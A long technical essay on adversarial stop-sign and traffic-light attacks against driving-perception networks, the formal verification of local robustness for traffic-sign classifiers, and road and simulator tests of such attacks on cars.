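Two months later, the sticker team reported in the short *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) that YOLO detected a stop sign with their new stickers only when the camera was close, which they thought was probably too late for a car to brake safely. They published full results the next year in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). The table shows the share of video frames in which each detector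 failed to find the stop sign. The team designed the patterns for YOLO and tested them unchanged on Faster R-CNN.

| Detector | Design | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These figures show that a physical sign can fool a detector, but they don't establish that a car would fail to stop. Filming began 30 feet (9 m) from the sign, and a car can stop gently in that distance only from about 14 mph or less. Eykholt and colleagues also noticed that the attack failed when distance or poor light hid the details of the pattern. If the details are still hidden at 37 m, the car gets the correct label in time. The rates count every frame without a detection, so they may include some in which the detector would have missed a clean sign too. The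 team said they had tested the detector in isolation and didn't know whether the attack would defeat a complete control system.

Three of the four critics changed their position in the same month as the note. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), they presented printed stop signs that Faster R-CNN often missed and YOLO sometimes missed. They needed very large changes to the whole face of the sign, and mostly failed when they limited the changes to one part of it. This conflicts with the sticker team's results less than it seems to, because they were designing for Faster R-CNN, which also gave the sticker team their weakest results.

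Their paper separates the results by distance, though only into far, medium and near. For one of the most heavily altered signs, with trees behind it, Faster R-CNN found the sign in 0 of 17 far frames, 4 of 14 medium ones and 8 of 11 near ones. It found a smaller clean sign nearby in every one of these frames. Faster R-CNN also did badly at a distance on one of the less altered signs, a type that Lu and colleagues describe as still detectable. It found this sign in only 2 of 17 far frames, compared with 16 of 17 for the clean sign, but in 19 of the 20 closer frames.

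The detector worked almost perfectly on that less altered sign, but only once the car had come closer. The overall rate of 57% doesn't show this difference. Whether a car would have stopped depends on how many metres "medium" was.

The clean signs were sometimes hard to detect too. In one set of videos with the sky behind the signs, Faster R-CNN missed the clean sign in all 19 frames filmed from far away.

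### Why not knock the sign over?

Gilmer and colleagues raised a different objection, that an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction has easier ways to do it than stickers. Designing stickers takes expertise and a lot of effort, and the stickers may not work on the network in the car. The attacker could instead cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. These methods require no knowledge of neural networks and work in any light and from any angle.

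Cars face such situations even without an attacker. Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Detectors also miss some normal signs. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that designers already need a control system that can safely handle errors in stop sign detection, including the complete absence of the sign.

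They mainly criticized papers, more than fifty by their count, that try to protect networks against very small changes to an image. These papers typically start from an image that the network classifies correctly and let an imagined attacker change it only within a fixed limit. A real vandal has no such limit, and the stickers of 2017 were large and obvious, so they don't fit the assumptions of many papers that cite altered stop signs as a motivation. A network could resist every tiny change to a picture of a stop sign and still fail when somebody sticks black and white rectangles on the real one.

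Stickers do have some advantages for an attacker. A sign on the ground affects human drivers too, and someone will probably report it. People still stop at a sign with a few odd stickers, so it might stay there for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers can benefit from less noticeable changes, which may go undetected for longer or be easier to deny. Stickers would therefore suit somebody who wanted to harm automated cars in particular and to do it repeatedly, which is a much narrower threat than the stop sign example usually suggests.

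Their point about missing signs is harder to answer. A car that can stop at a junction where the sign has disappeared, for instance by using a map, can usually also stop where stickers prevent its network from recognizing the sign, if its software gives the map priority over a label such as "Speed Limit 45". Such a car can avoid the bad state even if its network isn't robust to stickers at all.

Gilmer and colleagues also warn that making a classifier resist tiny deliberate changes may make it do worse on the unaltered signs that cars encounter every day. They doubt that anyone should want such a classifier.

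Researchers still use the same motivation. A recent survey, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), describes imperceptible changes as a "huge risk" to the use of artificial intelligence in automated driving. The sticker experiment weakly supports that claim, because anyone at the junction could have seen the stickers.

### Graffiti, dirt and fading

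The sticker experiment gives a good reason to care about robustness even without an attacker. The second classifier recognised 99.4% of the team's stop sign photographs, yet it misread one particular sign in at least 87.5% of the frames as the car approached. This is a measured case of the common-cause errors described in the previous section, which a high average score can hide.

Graffiti, dirt and fading also stay on a sign from one frame to the next, so a majority vote may not correct the errors they cause. Human drivers can still see a dirty sign, unlike one lying on the ground, and they will expect an automated car to stop at it.

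However, the sticker team searched for a pattern that would cause a particular error, and mud and ordinary wear will produce such a pattern much less often. None of these experiments measured how much less often this happens to real signs on real roads. Eykholt and colleagues include a photograph of a stop sign with real graffiti, but they use it to show what people overlook. The misses against a bright sky suggest that ordinary conditions can matter as much as deliberate changes to a sign, though this evidence comes from a few short videos of a small sign.

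To prevent such errors, the requirement derived for the invented car would have to cover signs with marks large enough to see, as well as faded colours and strong light behind the sign. If the network met this requirement and the car's software and brakes worked, the car would not run a dirty or stickered stop sign. If a bag covered the sign, the car would still need a map or some other reason to slow down.

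## Writing robustness as a formula for traffic-sign networks

To turn the worry about altered stop signs into something a program can check, most researchers use local robustness. They take one photograph, c, and let every pixel change by at most a small amount ε (epsilon):

for every x: if |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then class(f(x)) = class(f(c))

Here f is the network, and class returns the label with the highest score. Albarghouthi uses ε = 0.1 for a greyscale image whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a pixel of value 0.5 may take any value from 0.4 to 0.6. Because each pixel can change separately, the permitted images form a box with one dimension per pixel. The box contains slightly brighter and darker versions of the photograph, and many speckled versions that a camera is unlikely to produce.

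*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, collects several variants. Instead of fixing ε, one can find the smallest change that alters the label, or measure how often a network fails the test across many photographs. Their general version replaces "the same label" with a set of labels that the network must not return, which is usually, but not necessarily, every label except the correct one.

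### One run or two

The formula covers a single photograph. Seshia and colleagues use the term global robustness when the same requirement applies to every possible c, which makes it a different kind of property.

A run of a classifier takes one image and returns one label. Suppose c is a photograph that the network labels "stop". Because c is fixed, we can replace class(f(c)) with "stop", so the requirement becomes that every image in the box gets the label "stop". A single run can violate this, for example one that labels an image from the box "speed limit". Local robustness with c fixed is therefore a safety property, which Alpern and Schneider define through a set of permitted runs.

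If c can be any image, no single run breaks the requirement. A network that labels some image "speed limit" may or may not be robust, depending on whether it gives nearby images the same label, so we need a second run to tell.

No set of permitted runs can express global robustness. A network that labels every image "stop" is globally robust, so the set would have to include every run that ends in "stop". The same holds for every other label, so the set would contain all possible runs, and every network would pass.

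Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. Seshia and colleagues point out that two runs are always enough to expose a violation of global robustness, and that in theory such properties aren't much harder to check than ordinary safety properties. The usual method is to treat two copies of the network as one larger network that receives two images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the old version of the standard file format for verification tasks could not express a requirement that uses the same network more than once, and that researchers released a new version this year to fix this and other gaps.

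A more basic problem is that strict global robustness rules out every useful classifier. A photograph of a stop sign can be turned into a photograph of a speed limit sign in many steps, with no pixel changing by more than ε in any step. If the network labels both photographs correctly, its label has to change at some step, and the images just before and after that step violate the requirement. Only a network that gives every image the same label passes. Researchers therefore normally check networks only around chosen photographs, so their proofs don't cover images outside those neighborhoods.

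### A proof and a counterexample with two pixels

A made-up network with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, is enough to show how a program checks the formula. It computes two intermediate values and then a score for each of two labels:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5x₁)
- stop = 2h₁
- limit = h₂ + 0.5

For the image c = (0.8, 0.3), h₁ is 0.5 and h₂ is 0. The scores are then 1.0 for "stop" and 0.5 for "limit", so the network returns "stop".

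Now let each pixel change by up to 0.05. The box contains infinitely many images, so we calculate with ranges instead of single numbers, a method called interval arithmetic. The pixel x₁ lies between 0.75 and 0.85, and x₂ between 0.25 and 0.35. The smallest value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.4, and the largest is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.6. Continuing in the same way gives the middle column of the table.

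| Value | Range for ε = 0.05 | Range for ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| x₂ | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| stop | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| limit | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

With ε = 0.05, the score for "stop" is at least 0.8 and the score for "limit" is exactly 0.5. So every image in the box gets the label "stop", which proves local robustness for this image and this ε.

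With ε = 0.2, the ranges of the two scores overlap, so the proof fails. The overlap doesn't prove that a counterexample exists, because the two scores might reach their extremes at different images. But the image with the lowest permitted x₁ and the highest permitted x₂, which is (0.6, 0.5), is a counterexample because it scores 0.2 for "stop" and 0.7 for "limit".

For this network, the same corner of the box is always the worst case, so we can also calculate the ε at which robustness ends. At that corner, the "stop" score is 1 − 4ε and the "limit" score is 0.4 + 1.5ε (for ε above about 0.07). They are equal when ε is about 0.109. The network is locally robust at c for ε below that value, but not above it.

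Interval arithmetic often does worse on larger networks because it treats quantities that depend on the same pixel as if they could vary separately. Suppose a later layer added x₂ back to x₁ − x₂. The result is x₁, which for ε = 0.05 lies between 0.75 and 0.85. Interval arithmetic instead adds the range of x₁ − x₂ (0.4 to 0.6) to the range of x₂ (0.25 to 0.35) and gets 0.65 to 0.95, which is three times as wide. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything. Better tools track how each value depends on the inputs, and if the ranges are still too wide, they split the problem into smaller cases. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools of 2026 combine these two techniques and run on graphics processors.

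### Traffic signs in the verification competition

Ladner and colleagues organise VNN-COMP, a competition for such tools held every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

One set of tasks comes from Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timisoara, who trained three networks to recognise 43 types of German traffic sign. The networks are binarised, so much of their arithmetic uses only the values −1 and +1. This makes them small and fast enough for computers with limited power. Eraşcu and Postovan also tested two of the networks on Belgian and Chinese signs, using only the types that also exist in the German set.

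| Image size in pixels | Parameters | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,775,264 | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48 × 48 | 905,120 | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 81.54% | No test | No test |

Each network is tested on three randomly chosen German test images at five values of ε: 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, these are changes of 0.4% to 6%. The three networks together give 45 cases, and a tool has up to 480 seconds for each.

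In 2026, no tool proved any of the 45 cases. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, found counterexamples in 36 of them (80%) and left the other nine without an answer. Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples, and PyRAT found one.

A counterexample for one ε is also a counterexample for every larger ε, because the larger box contains the smaller one. The total of 36 counterexamples therefore means that at least eight of the nine images have one at ε = 15, and at least five have one at ε = 3. So a change of about 1% in the pixel values is enough to break the requirement for most of these images. Counterexamples can also be found quickly. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists at least 14 traffic-sign cases that α,β-CROWN refuted in under nine seconds each.

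The lack of proofs probably has two causes. In most cases the claim is false, so no proof exists. Binarised networks are also hard to verify with methods that calculate with ranges. If an intermediate value is known only to lie between −0.01 and 0.01, the next layer may receive either −1 or +1, so a tiny uncertainty becomes the largest possible.

Size alone doesn't explain this, because α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases for a general image classifier with 138 million parameters in the same competition. Some of these cases allow changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image. But the tasks' author chose the pixels at random beforehand, so each proof covers changes to only those pixels.

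Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but it may then label fewer images correctly. Another set of tasks in the 2026 competition uses networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects and animals. A network trained for ε = 2/255 labels 83.54% of the test images correctly, and for 66.04% of the images there is also a proof that the correct label holds throughout the box. For a network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255, the figures are 57.19% and 35.49%. Road signs are simpler than photographs of animals, so the loss may well be smaller for them. Still, these figures support the warning from Gilmer and colleagues that resistance to tiny changes can reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

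The competition also has cases for detectors, which don't need anyone to crop the sign first. One set uses a reduced version of YOLO that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. Under every permitted change to the image, at least one box the detector draws must have the right label and a high enough confidence. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, this requirement doesn't limit where the box is, so a detector could meet it while placing the object in the wrong part of the road. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 cases. For another detector, which uses a collection of Chinese traffic signs called CCTSDB, four tools each settled all 39 cases, proving 11 and refuting 28.

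Verification tools can have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one, although none did so on the traffic-sign classifiers. The organisers can check counterexamples but not claimed proofs, and they hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

Even 45 proofs out of 45 would be little evidence of how a car behaves at a junction, because they would cover only small changes to nine photographs, and a car's camera constantly produces new images that nobody can know in advance. A car could in principle run a verification tool on each image as it arrives, but α,β-CROWN took roughly 8.5 seconds to find one traffic-sign counterexample in 2024, and a car travelling at 30 mph covers about 114 m in that time.

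### One pixel on a traffic light

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes tests on the network that won a public competition held by Nexar, which had released more than 18,000 dashboard camera images. The network labels each image "red", "green" or "no traffic light" with more than 90% accuracy. After the researchers changed one pixel in a picture of a red light, the network labelled it "green" with 90% confidence.

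The researchers took 1,000 images, set aside those the network already labelled "green", and searched for changes that would make it label the remaining 500 "green" too. They succeeded with all 500, in about a fifth of a second per image. On average, they changed 3.23 of the 37,632 numbers in an image, or between one and three pixels, since each pixel consists of three numbers.

Their method is a guided search that looks for the parts of the image that stand out, tries changes there, and spends more time on the changes that seem promising. This can refute robustness but can't normally prove it. The researchers show that checking a fine enough grid of images would prove robustness if the network's scores can't change too abruptly, but they estimate that there are around 1000²⁰ possibilities even for small images.

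These changes, like those Huang and colleagues made to pictures of German signs, exist only in image files. A faulty camera pixel could have the same effect by accident, but only if it were in the right place and had the right value. The researchers also tested single images, so we don't know how often the network would have been wrong throughout a car's approach to a junction.

A run of wrong labels could be harder to handle at a traffic light than at a stop sign. The software can keep a correct stop-sign label from an earlier image because the sign doesn't change. It can't keep "red" in the same way, because the light will change, so it must act on new labels. Several wrong ones in a row could send a waiting car into the junction.

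### Stickers outside the box

As Gilmer and colleagues objected, stickers change pixels far more than such formulas allow. A black rectangle over part of a white letter might lower the pixels there from 0.9 to 0.1, a change of 0.8, which is more than 13 times the largest ε in the traffic-sign tasks. Pixels outside the rectangle don't change.

Choosing a larger ε doesn't help. At ε = 0.5, which is still much too small to include stickers, the box around any photograph contains the plain grey image in which every pixel is 0.5. The boxes around a stop sign and a speed limit sign therefore both contain this image, and the network can give it only one label. So no network that tells the two signs apart can be locally robust for both.

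The formula is also satisfied if the network gives c the wrong label and keeps that label throughout the box. This is easy to fix for test images because people have already labelled them, so class(f(c)) can be replaced with the correct label, as Seshia and colleagues do in their usual example. A misread photograph is then a counterexample even if no pixel is changed. This fix isn't available on the road, where nobody has labelled the images.

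Many ordinary difficulties also lie outside the box. When Eraşcu and Postovan moved their largest network from German to Belgian signs, its accuracy fell by about eight percentage points without any attacker. Checking small boxes around German photographs wouldn't have revealed this drop.

### Patches, camera movements and generated images

A better precondition for stickers limits where the image may change but not how much. Suppose a sticker covers a square of 5 × 5 pixels in an image of 30 × 30. The requirement is:

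for every position of the square, and every x that equals c outside the square: class(f(x)) = "stop"

The pixels inside the square can take any values, so the requirement covers every possible sticker design. The square has 26 × 26 = 676 possible positions, and each gives a separate box in which 25 pixels vary freely and 875 are fixed. The competition's file format already allows preconditions with several boxes. But the 2017 stickers were several separate rectangles, and even two squares have about 228,000 possible pairs of positions. A sticker on a real sign also changes size and shape in the image as the car approaches, so a square that is large enough at 60 m is too small at 20 m.

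Engineers can avoid checking the boxes one by one by designing the classifier to withstand patches. For example, a network can label narrow vertical strips of the image, and the classifier can output the most common label. Suppose a 30-pixel-wide image has 30 strips, each 4 pixels wide, with one starting at every column and the last few wrapping around to the left edge. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 8 strips. If 24 strips are labeled "stop" and 6 "speed limit", the worst possible patch changes the count to 16 against 14, and the classifier still outputs "stop". This proves robustness against every patch of that width, wherever it is and whatever is printed on it.

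However, each vote depends on a strip only 4 pixels wide, so such a classifier is likely to make more mistakes on clean signs. Two patches far enough apart can also touch 16 strips, in which case 24 votes are not enough. The guarantee works best against one compact sticker, which isn't what the 2017 team used.

Another option is to describe changes to the scene and calculate the images from them. Seshia and colleagues call this semantic robustness. They write s for a description of the scene, such as the positions of the signs and the light, and R(s) for the image that the camera would produce. If two scenes s and s′ are similar, the network's outputs for R(s) and R(s′) must be similar. With this definition, a few centimetres of dirt or a lower sun can count as a small change even though it changes thousands of pixels. But nobody has an exact R, and Seshia and colleagues described the existing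 work on such specifications as very preliminary.

Some tasks in the 2026 competition approximate R. One set, MetaRoom, concerns a camera that moves slightly inside a room. Its creators used a dense three-dimensional scan to calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases and refuted six. But the movements are very small, for example 0.01 mm forwards or backwards. A car at 30 mph travels that far in less than a millionth of a second. Verifying a car's approach from 60 m to 37 m in steps of this size would require more than a million proofs for a single sign in a single kind of light.

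Another set uses a second neural network, trained to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits. The verification tool treats this generator and the classifier as one large network, and the precondition limits a few numbers that control the generator. Six tools settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. Engineers could try the same with a generator that adds dirt or graffiti to traffic signs. The proof would cover only the dirt and graffiti that the generator can produce, so they would also need evidence that its images resemble real dirty or defaced signs.

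### Forbidding only the dangerous labels

Local robustness counts every wrong label the same, as do the test scores of Berghoff and colleagues. Seshia and colleagues write that "not all misclassifications are equally important", and their set of forbidden labels is one way to account for this. For a stop sign, the set could contain the speed limits and the signs that give the car priority, but not "yield".

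To try this on the two-pixel network, we can add a third label, "yield", whose score is always 0.75. For the image c, "stop" still has the highest score, 1.0. At ε = 0.2, the network breaks the strict requirement of local robustness, because the image (0.6, 0.5) now gets the label "yield". But the score for "limit" is never above 0.7 in this box, so no image in it gets that label, and the network meets the requirement that forbids only "limit".

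An image is a counterexample if a forbidden label scores higher than all the other labels. Requiring that "limit" never score higher than "stop" would be too strict, because the image (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.7 for "limit" and 0.2 for "stop" even though the network's answer is "yield". The competition's file format can express the correct condition too, so engineers could use it with existing tools.

Choosing which labels to forbid is harder. At a junction where a wall hides the cross road, labelling a stop sign "yield" can be dangerous too, and the photograph of the sign may not show the wall. If the list of forbidden labels depends only on the sign, it must either include every label that would be dangerous at the worst junction or leave some risk at junctions with a poor view.

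### Networks that return no sign label

Some driving networks estimate a distance from an image instead of returning a label. Engineers can't define robustness for these networks as keeping the same label, so they have to state how large an error they can accept.

This can be an advantage, because an error in metres is easy to use in a calculation about the car. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the stop line, and the invented car from earlier needs 37 m to brake gently. If the network never overestimates the distance by more than 2 m, the software can start braking when the estimate falls to 39 m, and the car will still have at least 37 m left. Only overestimates matter for stopping in time. Underestimates make the car brake early, so a separate limit on them would address the danger of being hit from behind.

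The 2026 competition includes a task of this type. A generator produces an image for a given distance, another network estimates the distance from that image, and the estimate must stay within a range slightly wider than the range of input distances. The two best tools each proved eight of the 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. So even with artificial images, the estimate could fall outside the permitted range in more than half the cases.

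A set of tasks about an aircraft on a taxiway extends the specification from the image to the control command. The inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its angle to that line, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A generator turns these four numbers into an image, and a controller network turns the image into a command. The command must stay within a stated margin of the value given by a simple linear formula. Nine tools settled all 60 cases, proving 59 and finding a counterexample for the other.

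This result is much better than the one for traffic signs, probably largely because only four numbers vary instead of thousands. The requirement is also more useful for a proof about the whole vehicle, because wherever it holds, engineers can replace the network with the linear formula and its margin, then calculate where the aircraft can go. The proofs still apply only to images from the generator, not from a real camera.

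Seshia and colleagues also discuss networks that turn camera images directly into driving commands, such as the one in an experimental Nvidia car. A stop sign might affect such a network's commands, but no output indicates whether the network has detected one. A requirement on its outputs would therefore have to be about braking. For example, it could require the network to command a deceleration of at least 3 m/s² for every image that the camera could produce 37 m from the line at 30 mph, with a stop sign that applies to the car. The precondition again needs a description of all those images.

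Seshia and colleagues find it much easier to specify the whole vehicle, and give this requirement for an emergency braking system:

always: if the car is moving, its distance to any obstacle is greater than Δ

Here Δ is a minimum safe distance. The requirement doesn't refer to pixels or labels, so it applies whatever the network returns. In earlier work, members of the team used vehicle requirements to choose which images to test. They note that this shows where to look for counterexamples but doesn't give a specification for the network. For a car that turns images directly into commands, engineers can similarly use the bad state of crossing the line without having stopped.

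## Altered stop signs in front of commercial cars

Manufacturers don't publish the networks in the cars they sell, so outsiders can't check those networks against a robustness formula. They can, however, drive a car past an altered sign and see whether the car reacts. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) did this with four production car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. The few earlier teams that tried their attacks on a commercial car had each used only one model.

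### Four cars on a parking roof

The four models come from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The team agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which model it left out or which result belongs to which car, so it calls the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

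The team tested hiding attacks, which aim to keep a car from detecting a sign at all. They reproduced three published methods: RP2, the sticker method for detectors that Eykholt and colleagues published in 2018; SIB, by Zhao and colleagues (2019); and FTE, by Jia and colleagues (2022). All three compute a pattern for a known network, but the cars' networks are secret, so the team computed the patterns for two substitutes, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped that they would also work on the cars. They used each method with each substitute on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, which made 12 altered signs.

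The team drove each car past the signs three times per setting, at 5 mph, on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each drive began about 50 m from the sign. An attack on a stop sign counted as successful if the dashboard didn't display the sign before the car passed it. For speed limit signs, the team checked the display as the car passed, because these cars show a new limit only once it applies.

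Every car displayed the clean signs in every run. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and substitute network, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two, RP2 computed for Faster R-CNN and SIB computed for YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Neither method hid the speed limit sign from the same car. FTE failed against every car, although Jia and colleagues had reported success against one unnamed commercial model.

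The overall success rate was 6.67%, or 6 drives out of 90. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for patterns tried on networks other than the ones they were computed for. Some of the difference may come from the unit of measurement, because earlier work generally counted video frames and Wang and colleagues counted whole drives.

Three runs are also very few. An attack that works in half of all drives has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row, so a single result of 0 out of 3 is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. Twenty-eight such results are much stronger evidence that most of these patterns don't work on these cars. The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but this is generous because it counts the sales of all five brands, including one the team didn't test, and assumes that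 one car model represents a whole brand.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues then investigated why the attacks did so badly. They parked each car, displayed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign on record in every run, even after 60 seconds, and cleared it only when they passed its position, while C1 never kept it on record. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within about three seconds.

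The team calls this "spatial memorization" and thinks it may be a major reason for the failures. If one second of detection is enough to store a sign, a hiding attack has to succeed throughout the approach, whereas a faking attack, which makes a car detect a sign that isn't there, has to succeed only once.

The results for each car fit this explanation only partly:

| Car | Sign | Remembers the sign | Combinations that hid it |
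|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Memory can't explain why all six attacks failed on C1, which doesn't remember signs, and both successful attacks were against a car that does. A simpler explanation is that patterns computed for YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN often don't fool other networks. Memory probably also contributes to the failures in cars that have it, since it defeats any pattern that works only part of the time, but nobody can separate the two causes without the cars' network outputs for each frame.

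### The arithmetic of hiding and faking

The effect of memory is easy to calculate. Suppose a car can detect a clean sign from a distance d, travels at speed v, and needs t seconds of detection to store a sign. The approach then has m = d / (v × t) segments, each long enough for the car to store the sign. Suppose also that an attack succeeds in each segment with probability x, independently of the others.

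A hiding attack has to succeed in all m segments, so its success rate for the whole approach is

x × x × … × x = xᵐ

A faking attack fails only if it fails in every segment, which has probability (1 − x)ᵐ. Its success rate is therefore

1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and five segments, hiding succeeds in about 3% of approaches and faking in about 97%, although the two attacks would have the same success rate if counted by frames.

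If the rates differ between segments, we multiply them. When Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the network, the RP2 stickers hid a stop sign from the detector YOLO v2 in 56.8% of frames on average. In successive 5 m ranges, from the nearest to the farthest (25 to 30 m), the rates were 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100%. A car travelling at 10 m/s (22 mph) that needs one second to store a sign covers three 10 m segments. Averaging the rates in pairs gives 25.9%, 44.6% and almost 100%, and their product is about 12%. If the car needs half a second, there are six segments and the product is 0.65%. The team averaged over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second, and got 6.6%.

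| Method | Frames in which the sign was hidden | System-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The ranking of hiding and faking attacks can also change depending on whether success is measured per frame or at system level. Zhao and colleagues designed SIB attacks of both kinds. Per frame, when the attacker has full knowledge of the network, the hiding attack is about three times as successful as the faking attack. At system level, faking succeeds in 87.6% of approaches and hiding in 45.1%.

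These formulas depend heavily on segments being independent. The same stickers are on the sign throughout the approach, so errors in different segments probably share a cause. In the extreme case where an attack works either in every segment or in none, hiding and faking both succeed with probability x, however many segments there are. The road test gives some evidence of this dependence, because every combination succeeded either three times or not at all. The true rate is therefore probably higher than xᵐ for hiding and lower than 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ for faking.

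The formula also implies that attacks are less likely to succeed at low speeds. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 m, which gives it 13 one-second chances to store the sign. At 30 mph, it gets about two. An attack with x = 0.9 would succeed in about 25% of the slow approaches but 81% of the fast ones. The team chose 5 mph for safety, because it was the limit on the roof, but some patterns that failed at that speed might work at normal speeds. The two attacks on C2 succeeded despite the low speed, so they must have hidden the sign almost continuously.

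### What must be on record, and when

A car that remembers signs is in the bad state if the driver or the software has to react and no stop sign is on record. Whether this happens depends on the whole sequence of frames up to that moment, so a wrong label in one frame isn't itself the bad state. The invented car reaches that moment at distance D, by which its software must have stored "stop".

Memory makes the network's task easier where there is a stop sign, because the network only needs to detect the sign in one stretch of frames before D that is long enough for the car to store it. Local robustness requires far more. On a road without a stop sign, memory makes the task harder, because the network must never detect a sign for long enough for the car to store it.

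The parking-roof test used a weaker condition than this, because the stop sign only had to appear on the dashboard before the car passed it. That is reasonable at 5 mph, when the invented car can stop in about 2 m. At 30 mph, it needs 20 m even if it brakes hard, so it could not stop in time if it first stored the sign at 10 m, yet the test would still have counted the attack as a failure.

The team also recorded only what the dashboard displayed. A person drove, so the results don't show whether any of these cars would have braked for the sign. A driver watching the road can still see the sign and stop when the display stays blank.

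Wang and colleagues also did not test attacks that make a car misclassify one sign as another, which was the aim of the original sticker experiment. If a car stores "speed limit 45" when it is far from the sign and detects "stop" when it is closer, the result depends on whether the new label replaces the old one. They leave this question to a later study.

### A simulated car that brakes

Some of the same researchers had already tested attacks on a car that brakes, though only in a simulator. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) counted how often the car crossed the stop line, which is the first of the three candidate bad states for the invented car.

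Researchers printed full-size altered stop signs, put them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m. For each range of distances, they measured how often a detector missed the sign. They then randomly deleted a simulated car's stop sign detections at the same rates. The car had tracking, planning and control software, and it approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

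The team tested five pairs of attack and detector. Four of the attacks hid the sign in 41% to 71% of frames, and the fifth in 5%. When the car reliably stopped for a clean sign, none of the attacks made it cross the stop line. The tracking software always registered the sign before the car reached its braking distance, about 15 m at 30 mph. For example, between 15 and 20 m, YOLO v3 still detected the sign altered by the SIB attack in 90.4% of frames.

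The team also filmed a clean sign, so we can see how much of the RP2 result was due to the stickers. The 56.8% in the later paper comes from the rates for the stickered sign.

| Distance | YOLO v2 missed the clean sign | YOLO v2 missed the stickered sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
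| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |

The clean sign's average is 49.6%, about seven points below the stickered sign's 56.8%. Beyond 10 m, the detector found the stickered sign at least as often as the clean one. Most of the 56.8% therefore reflects the detector's short range, and the stickers reduced detection only within 10 m, where a car at 30 mph could no longer stop in time. The system-level rate separates the two signs better, because it is 0% for a clean sign that the detector always finds within 10 m.

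However, the finding that the car never crossed the line depended on how hard it could brake. With FTE and YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the car never crossed when it braked at 6 m/s² with any of the three tracker settings. When it braked at 3.4 m/s², the rate that road engineers design for, it crossed in 20% of runs with one setting and 50% with another. By the stopping-distance formula, the car needs about 36 m to stop at the gentler rate, up from about 20 m, and FTE hid the sign much more often at the longer distance. Across all six combinations of braking rate and tracker setting, the car crossed in about 18% of runs.

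Wang and colleagues also designed versions of RP2 and FTE for the distances at which the car has to decide whether to brake. These versions raised the share of runs in which the car crossed the line by about 70 percentage points on average. With the new version of FTE against YOLO v5, the car crossed the line in 80% of runs at 30 mph and in all runs at 35 mph.

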